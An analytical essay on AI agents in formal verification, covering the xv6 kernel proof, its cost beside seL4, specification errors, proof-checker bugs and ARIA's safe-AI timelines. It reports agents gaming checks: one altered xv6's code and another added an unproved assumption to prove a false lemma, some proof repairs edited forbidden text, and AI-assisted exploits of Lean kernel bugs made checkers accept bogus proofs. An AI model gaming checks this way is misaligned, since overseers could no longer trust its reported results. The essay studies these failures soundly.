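The project that came closest to starting from scratch is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-style kernel that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT describe going from an idea to a finished proof in 102 days with Claude Code agents. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

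The main theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can only print "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. For this to be true, the kernel, the file system, the shell and the `echo` program all have to work correctly, even though eight processor cores run at once and the power could fail at any moment.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, helped design its intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing abstractions. In the file system, the agents specified every operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which became too complicated to handle. They finished only after the researchers made them define files, directories and a directory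 tree.

Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal, so the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. One lemma was false because of a bug in xv6. An agent trying to prove it first changed the kernel's code, and on another attempt added an unproved assumption. The researchers' safeguards caught both.

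| Project | Size | Elapsed time | What the proof covers | Where the specification came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickey's system | 22,000 lines of Lean | 1 week | Small compiler, task-switching program, part of a chip | Hickey's prose, which agents formalized |
| CertiCoq pass | 7,800 lines of Rocq | 96 hours | One pass preserves a program's behaviour | Adapted from an earlier human proof |
| CompCert4Lean | 149,000 lines in the original | 6 weeks | The compiler's core preserves a program's behaviour | Copied from CompCert |
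| xv6 | 6,657 lines of code, 1.6 million of proof | 102 days | Kernel safety and console output | The researchers, with agents drafting the intermediate parts |

### xv6 beside seL4

A fair comparison should exclude the 2.2 person-years spent designing and coding seL4, because xv6 already existed. It should include the work on seL4's tools, because the 102 days include building the framework for xv6's proof. The figure for human effort on xv6 assumes that the proof's two authors worked on it full-time and that nobody else contributed.

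| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Elapsed time | 4¼ years | 102 days |
| Human effort | 20.5 person-years | 0.56 person-years |
| Person-years per 1,000 lines of code | 2.7 | 0.08 |

Human effort per line fell by a factor of about 32, and elapsed time by a factor of about 15. *The Prover Is the Judge* similarly estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40 for small security programs. Both sets of figures come from people describing their own work.

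The two kernel proofs cover different things. The seL4 team proved functional correctness, which rules out endless loops. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything. But it also covers the startup code, the assembly code and several cores running at once, which seL4's 2009 proof assumed or left out. The seL4 team also designed its kernel with proof in mind, unlike xv6's designers. Overall, xv6 doesn't look easier to verify.

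AI doesn't account for the whole factor of 32, though. The seL4 team had to build its own model of C, and many of its engineers were learning to use a proof assistant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an official formal model of the processor and from Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run at the same time. Nobody has verified a similar kernel by hand with these newer tools, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction came from the tools.

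The comparison also counts only people's labor, not the agents' computing. At $150,000 per person-year, verifying 6,657 lines at seL4's rate would cost $2.7 million. The agents' computing would have to cost about $26,000 a day to cancel the saving. The combinatorics textbook project, which used thousands of agents, spent about $14,000 a day, so the saving in money was probably large too.

The length of a proof no longer indicates how much human work it took. seL4 has about 27 lines of proof per line of code, and xv6 has 240. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, a proof of 1.6 million lines would take 160 person-years. Many older estimates start from the expected length of the proof. Doing that for a world model would greatly overestimate the human work in a project that uses agents.

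### When verified software changes

AI also seems to be making verified software cheaper to change. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve their Lean version of CompCert without breaking its main theorem. A set of 29 test programs ran 11.7% faster when compiled with the result than with the original CompCert. Given 24 hours with the Rocq version, the same model gained 2.3%. With only one run of each, the gap between Lean and Rocq may be partly luck. But in both cases the model changed an optimizing compiler and repaired its proof within a day.

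*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested repair more systematically, running five AI workflows on 12 broken Isabelle proofs for a total of 180 runs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the resulting repairs, but in six of those the AI had edited text it wasn't allowed to change, which left 138 valid repairs.

Changing what a proof is meant to show is still slow. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that revising existing specifications took longer than anything else, because a change could affect many files and problems appeared one at a time, with each round taking about an hour. Having other agents criticize a design before the proof began helped a great deal. One agent had struggled for two days with the proof about xv6's disk cache. After a few hours of these reviews, it finished the proof in about two hours.

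### ARIA's red-team trial

Almost all of these figures come from experts reporting on their own projects. A call for proposals that ARIA opened in 2026 should provide a more independent test. It will fund a few "Blue Teams" to build security software good enough for real use. AI will do much of the work, and the most important security properties will have machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner will attack each finished system.

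The attacks will test whether the assumptions behind the proofs hold in practice. To measure cost, the teams would also need to record their hours and computing bills. A team of five puts about 0.8 person-years into an eight-week sprint, which is enough to verify about 300 lines of code at seL4's rate or about 9,000 at xv6's. A sprint is therefore long enough to tell the two rates apart, even if the teams fall well short of xv6's.

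## Which costs remain when proofs are cheap?

If AI had made verifying the seL4 kernel 100 times cheaper and changed nothing else, the whole project would still have cost about half of what it did. AI also speeds up design, coding and tool-building, so the saving can be far larger. Most of the remaining human work goes into deciding what to prove and checking that the formal specification expresses it.

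### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. It applies to any job with several parts:

new total = (part 1 ÷ its speed-up) + (part 2 ÷ its speed-up) + …

About 12 of seL4's 25 person-years went on verifying the kernel itself, a cost that *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system built on seL4, considers too high for most systems. If that work became 100 times cheaper and the other 13 person-years did not change, the new total would be:

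12 ÷ 100 + 13 ≈ 13.1 person-years

The project would be 1.9 times cheaper. Making the proof completely free would save only another six weeks or so of one person's time.

The other 13 person-years went mostly to tools, libraries and design, and AI agents now do much of that work too. The table uses the seL4 team's more careful count of 22.7 person-years: 11 on the two proofs, 9 on tools and libraries, 2.2 on design and code, and 0.5 on specifications. Every row assumes that the proofs take one-hundredth of the original effort, and the other speed-ups are also assumptions.

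| Speed-up of the other work | Person-years left | Overall saving | Specification's share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 1.9 times | 4% |
| Tools 10 times | 3.7 | 6 times | 13% |
| Tools 100 times, design and code 10 times | 0.9 | 25 times | 54% |
| The same, if specification really took 2.5 person-years | 2.9 | 8 times | 86% |

The last row counts two of the design proof's eight person-years as specification, because the seL4 team changed its specifications hundreds of times while writing that proof. The two person-years are a guess, but counting them this way reduces the overall saving from 25-fold to 8-fold.

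Verifying xv6 took about 1/32 as much human effort per line as verifying seL4. Less effort on the proofs alone could have reduced the total by a factor of at most 2.2, so the tools must also have taken much less effort. The two researchers spent 0.56 person-years on xv6, largely on planning, specifications and prompts. The seL4 team recorded a similar amount of effort for specifications alone.

### From intent to specification

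The idea that specification limits verification predates AI agents. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) is subtitled "Specification is the New Bottleneck". It cites a C program of about 2,500 words and symbols that needed about 7,700 words and symbols of annotation, and reports a similar ratio for Microsoft's Hyper-V.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears more than once. A formal specification has to define which result is correct, and Lahiri's central point is that only the user can say whether that definition matches what they wanted.

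A specification can be wrong by requiring too little of the output or by assuming too much about the input. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification with both faults, for a function that swaps upper and lower case. It left the output for most characters unconstrained, required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted it. A grid specification that excluded heatwaves would also assume too much about the input, and would make the proof easier.

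Some wrong specifications look complete. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes one for a program that should sort a list and remove repeats. Besides requiring ascending order, it says that for every number x:

x is in the result ↔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result)

An AI model found that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. No number is in an empty list, so the left side is false for every x. No number occurs exactly once in it either, so the right side is also false, and the two sides always match. The specification should say that x is in the result exactly when it is in the input, and separately that nothing occurs twice in the result. The faulty version came from CLEVER, a benchmark with human-written reference specifications.

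Formal languages also have conventions that mislead readers. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality containing n^(3/2) that an AI tool translated into Lean. Lean treated 3/2 as a division of whole numbers and rounded it down to 1. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved the resulting inequality, which was not the intended one. Tao wrote that he was probably to blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

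### How often formal statements miss the meaning

The most direct test is *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of them didn't match the textbook. In one, the translated statement was that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is false in Lean because mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but lacks the identity.

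Newer models did far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the statements in one attempt, without tools. An AI judge checked the translations, and a review of those it rejected found only four real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so the true error rates could be higher.

Three other papers tested specifications for programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turned AI-written specifications into runnable checks and tried them on cases from a programming competition, including inputs competitors had written to break one another's solutions. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that older models had written together with proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) ran hidden tests on programs that had already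 passed verification.

| Test | AI system | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, textbook statements | GPT-5.2 agent | at least 27% of well-formed statements |
| | GPT-6 Astra | at least 0.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.4% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, competition problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% of tasks |
| | other leading models of early 2026 | 42–49% of tasks |
| Wang and colleagues, verified programs | GPT-4o and other older models | 24% of programs |
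| Vempaty and colleagues, verified programs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% and 15% on two benchmarks |

The rows measure different things, so they can't show how fast AI is improving at writing specifications for programs. The two bottom rows do show that a verified program can easily be wrong. Wang and colleagues' headline figure is worse, with only 42% of verified programs passing all their checks. But more than half of the programs that failed did so only because an attempt to prove the specification equivalent to a reference was unsuccessful, which isn't proof of an error.

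Completely empty specifications seem to be rare. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures, classing 60 as weak specifications and only four as trivial ones. A weak specification is harder for a reviewer to spot than a trivial one because most of it is right.

Even a low error rate can leave several mistakes in a large specification. The main theorem about seL4's invariants relies on 949 definitions. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, about five would be wrong on average, and the chance that all were right would be below 1%. The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,400 for an even chance that all were right. Not every error would affect safety, but someone would have to find out which ones did.

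### How long would people need to check it?

Hickey, who never read the agents' proofs, reduces review to whether the proof passed the checker and whether it proves the intended statement. Ammann expects the same pattern across ARIA's programme. She writes that as AI takes over proving, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people think it means.

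ARIA has moved £18 million set aside for training AI models into tools for modelling and verification, because AI progressed faster than the agency expected. Some of these tools should help people and AI write specifications together, or help experts state requirements that nobody has written down. Others should help people audit the result by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann wants a small human team to direct and check the work of a much larger fleet of agents.

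To estimate the reading time roughly, we can assume that a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year and checks 50 lines an hour if the definitions are straightforward, or 10 if they are dense mathematics.

| Text to review | Lines | At 50 lines an hour | At 10 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's specification | 4,900 | 98 hours | 490 hours |
| Model of one power grid | 100,000 | 1 person-year | 5 person-years |
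| Model of much of science and society | 10 million | 100 person-years | 500 person-years |

One reading is unlikely to be enough. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes an AI-written definition of a small formal language that went through six independent reviews before the team froze it. It failed four of them, although the agents' own checks had fully passed every time. If a grid model also needed six full reviews, reading it would take 6 to 30 person-years. That is far less than the 140 to 290 person-years its proofs would take at seL4's rates, but it could easily become the largest remaining cost. The reading estimate also excludes the work of checking whether each line is true of the real grid.

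Reviewers may not need to read every line. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that finds inputs where different readings of a request give different results and asks the user about them. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, they want each element only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tasks were short benchmark problems, so it isn't clear how many such questions a grid model would require.

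### Can AI review specifications too?

AI can also draft, test and attack specifications, which weakens the claim that specification will stay a human job. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) provides the best evidence. The researchers ran three AI systems on the CLEVER benchmark, and the systems found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 human-written specifications. The benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. The strongest system, built on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a specification that it judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems, counting every version it tried. The researchers inspected its verdicts and found them reliable.

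People and AI made different kinds of mistakes. In 48 of the 80 faulty human specifications, people had misused Lean, for example by writing "P and Q" when they meant "if P, then Q". The AI system made mistakes less often, and most of them were missing requirements. Human reviewers also miss errors. Lahiri recalls that experts rated one AI-written specification "strong", but an automated check showed that an empty list always satisfies it. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16% of the human-written statements in one widely used mathematics benchmark and 38% in another. So human work should not be treated as the reliable standard, at least on short problems.

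Several methods let AI look for errors without a correct specification to compare against:

- *P³* (2026) deliberately corrupts a program's outputs. If the corrupted outputs still satisfy the specification, it is too weak.
- *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) has a model translate a formal rule back into words and then formalize it again. If the two formal versions aren't equivalent, some meaning probably got lost.
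- In *Specula* (2026), agents write formal models of real distributed systems and check that the models match the code.

The method in *Specula* applies to much more than single functions, but it needs code to compare the model with. No such code exists for the weather or for a power grid's customers.

An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI author. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of an AI system's own review. When the system kept failing to prove them, it rewrote more and more of the proof. A person then constructed counterexamples to the statements.

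Suppose an AI-written specification contains ten errors and an AI reviewer misses 26% of them, the share of failures that an AI judge missed in Agarwal and colleagues' test. On average, 2.6 errors would remain. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to about 0.7 if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, but would leave all 2.6 if it missed the same errors.

Using models from two companies isn't enough to make reviewers independent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the researchers warn that different models' errors are correlated. Shared sources also limit independence. Wang and colleagues used two checks that relied on the same reference specifications, so the checks could agree even when a reference was wrong. The researchers examined 61 suspicious references and marked 36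 as possibly defective.

To be truly independent, a reviewer would therefore have to work from the original requirements, without seeing the author's reasoning, and produce a counterexample or a second specification. Sosso and colleagues' results support writing a second specification. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of CLEVER's faulty reference specifications, because a program can often satisfy a faulty one. Comparing the references with newly written specifications exposed most of the rest.

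The comparison also found 13 problems where both specifications were defensible readings of the description. More AI review wouldn't settle these, because somebody has to decide what they want. The author and reviewer may also be untrustworthy in the same way. Ammann says it is an open question for the programme how aligned and reliable AI models will remain, and that the answer affects how much of this work people can hand over.

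### Computing, proof checkers and agreement

Person-year totals leave out the agents' computing bills. At the textbook project's $14,000 a day, computing for the 102 days of work on xv6 would have cost about $1.4 million. With that bill included, the verification would still have been cheaper than at seL4's rate, but by less than half. The real bill was probably much smaller, because the xv6 project probably ran far fewer agents.

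**Proof checkers.** A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it, and in 2026 AI became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. On 22 July, Lean fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The bug let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers (Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The "disproof" exploited another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later release fixed three more, all found through adversarial testing by AI.

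Bugs outside the kernel can also make proof checking unreliable. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean appearing to approve a nonsense proof because of a bug in how it cuts up strings.

The usual defence is to run each proof through several independently written checkers, which costs little. But the release notes for Lean (2026) describe how Kumar combined the kernel bug behind the false disproof with an unrelated bug in nanoda, one such checker, so that both accepted the same bogus proof. This matters more for guaranteed-safe AI than for ordinary mathematics, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug instead of a proof. Keeping checkers sound will take continuing work, though much less than the proofs once did.

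People still have to agree on what to prove. A grid specification has to state what risk of blackout is acceptable and who loses power first in a shortage, and regulators, companies and customers will disagree about both. ARIA's programme includes research on how groups can deliberate over such choices and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Ammann also points out that a regulator who accepts a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system actually in use.

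Twenty representatives who each spent one day a week for two years negotiating a specification would put in eight person-years, more than all the work left in the three cheapest cases for seL4. AI could draft compromises and show each side the consequences of a choice, but the people affected would still have to accept the result.

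## Would the work fit in the time its proponents allow?

A verified model that needs 2,000 person-years of work at historical rates might take 200 people about 15 years to build. If AI agents wrote the proofs, the same team might still need about six years, because design, review and field tests would take time. That would fit the longer time limits proponents have set, but not the forecasts of human-level AI before 2030.

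### From person-years to calendar time

A model of one power grid would take roughly 2,000 person-years if effort grows with the square of the model's length. A team of 200 could finish it in ten years only if everyone started on the first day and nobody had to wait for anyone else.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. If everyone talked to each of their colleagues for 15 minutes a week, each person would spend just over two hours a week talking in a team of ten and about 50 hours in a team of 200. Managers avoid this by giving separate parts to separate groups, but that only works if the parts of the model are fairly independent.

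Hiring also takes time. If the team grew steadily from zero to 200 people over four years, it would do 400 person-years of work in that time instead of the 800 that a full team would do, and it would finish two years later.

Some of the work can't be spread across 200 people at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2,000 person-years consist of:

- 100 on the core design, meaning the main definitions and how the parts fit together, which at most 25 people can usefully work on at once
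- 1,700 on tools, models of components, and proofs
- 200 on writing and reviewing specifications

The model then runs beside the real grid for a year, so that engineers can compare the two in every season. The table shows how many years each stage takes, assuming the stages run one after another and the whole team is available from the start.

| Stage | People only | Agents write the proofs | Agents also speed up design and specification |
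|---|---|---|---|
| Core design | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tools, components and proofs | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Specifications | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Comparison with the real grid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The middle case assumes that agents reduce the human effort on tools, components and proofs by a factor of 32, as in the verification of the xv6 kernel. That work then takes 53 person-years instead of 1,700. Total human effort falls from 2,000 person-years to about 350, nearly a factor of six, but calendar time falls only by a factor of 2.3. Even instant proofs would save only three more months. The last case assumes that AI also speeds up work on the core design by a factor of four and work on the specifications by a factor of two.

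Real teams would overlap the stages. If they began the proofs two years before the design was finished, the first total would fall to 12.5 years, but they would have to redo some proofs when the design changed.

### What agents can do in parallel

Agents avoid most of the problems Brooks described. A company can start a thousand copies of a model without training each one separately, and stop them when the work runs out. Once someone has settled the statements of a thousand lemmas, a thousand agents can work on them at once. Several can also try different proofs of the same lemma, because only one has to pass the checker.

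The agents' results still have to fit together, and existing proof software makes this harder because it was designed for people. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to give each agent its own copy of the models and proofs, so that agents can work without waiting for each other and synchronize their copies later. If two agents made incompatible changes, the system would identify the constraint they had violated, not just the lines that differed. Adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking everything else.

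Better tools can't remove the dependencies between parts of the work. If the definition of a blackout depends on how the model represents a district, a thousand agents can propose versions of both, but someone has to choose one of each before the proofs that use them can count. David Demitri Africa, writing about how AI will change alignment research, expects senior researchers who are good at setting direction to become much more valuable as the cost of carrying out their ideas falls. The xv6 project fits this prediction, since its agents were good at proving well-specified functions but poor at choosing abstractions. In the worked example, the scarce people are the 25 who do the core design.

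### The dates proponents set

Dalrymple's roadmap, which Kolly and Segerie published in 2023, set dates for projects and agreements but none for completing the world model. It scheduled the first research projects for that summer and the first projects inside AI companies by the end of the year. In late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest, the companies would formally agree to invest more in the plan. An international consortium to build the system would follow by 2029, early enough that people who want rapid AI progress wouldn't see it as a slowdown. Kolly and Segerie added that the major companies would have to stop developing larger AI models for at least a year.

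In the 2024 programme thesis, Dalrymple set a limit for the whole effort. The goal was to use AI with quantitative guarantees to defend humanity against rogue AI, well enough that people could safely use superhuman agents. Dalrymple wanted to show that this was possible in under 15 years, with more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. A simplified game-theoretic model supplied the reasons for these limits, and a chart placed three cases in it:

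| Case | Years of research needed | Share of unconstrained AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% |

At 30 years, the players are in a deadlock, in which cooperating isn't worth it even if everyone does. Between about 14 and 25 years, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each gains by breaking away. Below about 14 years, they are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to cooperate as long as the others do.

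The drop from 30 years to 13 is a change in what people believe, which a convincing demonstration could cause without shortening the work. Counted from 2024, ten years of research would end in 2034 and 15 in 2039.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) described a much faster path. In its hopeful scenario, groups adapt an open AI model in 2025 to generate verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. They thought an AI tool might by then turn a specification into a verified program "in an afternoon".

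The forecast about theorems was, if anything, too cautious, since OpenAI's agents found their machine-checked Navier–Stokes proof about two years later, in September 2026. Software has taken longer. Verifying xv6 took 102 days, and in May 2026 Ammann still thought the ability to verify software was far behind the ability to write it.

Physical projects have moved even more slowly. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock and proving that it can't be picked. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at up to ten to one, that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026. A researcher who co-wrote the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI took the other side, and they agreed that success required at least three consistent copies of the lock. The researcher later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project combining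 physical and digital security had started in the previous six months. Faster theorem proving by AI would not remove the delay in starting such projects.

### How long outsiders thought it would take

One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post guessed that the simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6". The six years presumably run from 2023 to 2029, although the roadmap called only for a consortium by 2029.

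If effort is proportional to size, historical rates imply a low estimate of 14,000 person-years for a ten-million-line model of much of science and society. That would take 200 people 70 years, or 2,000 people seven years if the work divided perfectly. These figures are close to 60 and 6 years, so those two timelines could almost describe the same job with teams of different sizes.

The estimate depends more on how effort grows with size than on how much AI helps. If AI cut the work 32-fold, 14,000 person-years would become about 440, or just over two years for 200 people. But if effort grows with the square of size, the low estimate is 16 million person-years, and the same reduction would leave 500,000, or 2,500 years for the same team. The 32-fold figure comes from xv6, a program of fewer than 7,000 lines, and nobody has tested whether it holds for a model more than a thousand times as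 long.

Another participant in the online debate thought provable safety would take a Manhattan Project of five to ten years, even with powerful AI assistance, and called this "a pretty confident lower bound." A proponent replied that if AI progresses as fast as some people forecast, it will do most of the work. The critic accepted this, but was more worried about changing how people work and upgrading infrastructure, especially physical equipment. The proponent answered that programmers won't have to learn formal verification, only to ask AI for it. That is a reasonable answer for software, but people would still have to install new physical equipment, such as a controller in every substation.

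People may also put off the decision to start. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect demand for secure infrastructure to surge only after an AI-powered attack brings down something like a power grid or the financial system. They therefore recommend preparing detailed plans beforehand. Teams could finish much of the design and specification then, so that work wouldn't delay the response.

One of the 2023 post's two authors later judged that Dalrymple's plan was "probably not going to happen in time". The author thought the plan was on track politically, because Dalrymple had secured funding and prominent supporters, but not technically. The author had also come to see international coordination as an even bigger bottleneck than expected.

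### How ARIA changed course

ARIA originally planned to pay for much of the AI development. Under the 2024 thesis, a single British institution would have adapted leading AI models to write world models, reason about them, prove safety guarantees and train controllers.

ARIA cancelled this strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed. In ARIA's interview about the decision, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same trend. Dalrymple now expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive "by default", and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the strand "right now". ARIA redirected the £18 million for this work to tools.

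ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Projects already under way could finish, including one in which a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. Work like these interviews has to happen before anyone can write a useful specification.

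The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified safeguards. In the 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as programme director, writes that international agreement on this is now less likely to come in time, so the programme concentrates on making society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity. The lower chance of agreement also weakens the case for the 15-year window, which was an estimate of how long cooperating countries and companies might be willing to wait. Without their agreement, the time available depends on how fast AI advances.

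The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. One reason Dalrymple gave for choosing software was that people can test and improve it faster than physical systems, which matters because AI may change society sooner than expected. A verified firewall should fit comfortably in that time, since a team of five working at xv6's rate would need about two months. A full grid model wouldn't fit, even on the worked example's most optimistic assumptions. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another funding call for applications in 2027.

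### When faster AI helps

Many of the people who worry most about timing expect advanced AI within a few years. Goldhaber and Omohundro cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2029. Others reject such early dates, and some forecasters expect advanced AI to take decades.

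If the 200 people in the worked example started in January 2027, they would finish in mid-2041 without AI, in spring 2033 if agents wrote the proofs, and in late 2029 if AI also sped up design and specification. Only the last, most optimistic case meets a 2029 deadline, and barely, while a forecast of 2045 leaves enough time for all three. The example covers only one grid model, and the defence against rogue AI that Dalrymple had in mind would take much more work.

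Faster AI progress helps the project if it takes more years off the work than off the time available. In the example, agents that write the proofs save about eight years. The project gains about three years if the same progress brings advanced AI forward from 2045 to 2040, but loses about seven if advanced AI arrives in 2030.

Once agents write the proofs, further progress in proving can save only three more months. If that progress also makes advanced AI arrive a year earlier, the project is worse off unless AI speeds up design, specification or testing as well. ARIA's decision to invest in tools that help people write and check specifications therefore makes sense, because AI companies are already improving AI's ability to prove theorems.

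A team might also finish sooner by waiting for better AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest preparing for future tools instead of starting large projects with current ones. They suggest that a year's work on an industrial control system in 2024 might take an afternoon two years later. If that forecast is right, waiting two years would be quicker for a five-year job but not for a one-year job. The team could spend the wait on specifications and measurements that it would need anyway.

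Waiting for AI that can do the work is risky if that AI is also dangerous. Kolly and Segerie thought that building the full world model would require AI more capable than one that can publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They regarded the ability to publish there as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI. If they are right, there may be no safe period in which AI is capable enough to build the model.

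Machine-checked proof weakens this objection, because people can use an agent's proof without trusting the agent. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. The choice of what to put in the world model is harder to check this way. A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues says that the more someone doubts that people can safely use vast amounts of AI labour for safety research, the less hopeful they should be about the approach.

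Governments and companies could also try to slow AI development. Omohundro signed an open letter calling for a pause, but he expects a pause to add only a little time. He thinks the extra time would have lasting value only if people used it to build provably safe systems. In the worked example, delaying dangerous AI by two years would help much more than making the agents' proofs instant, provided the team kept the AI tools it already had.
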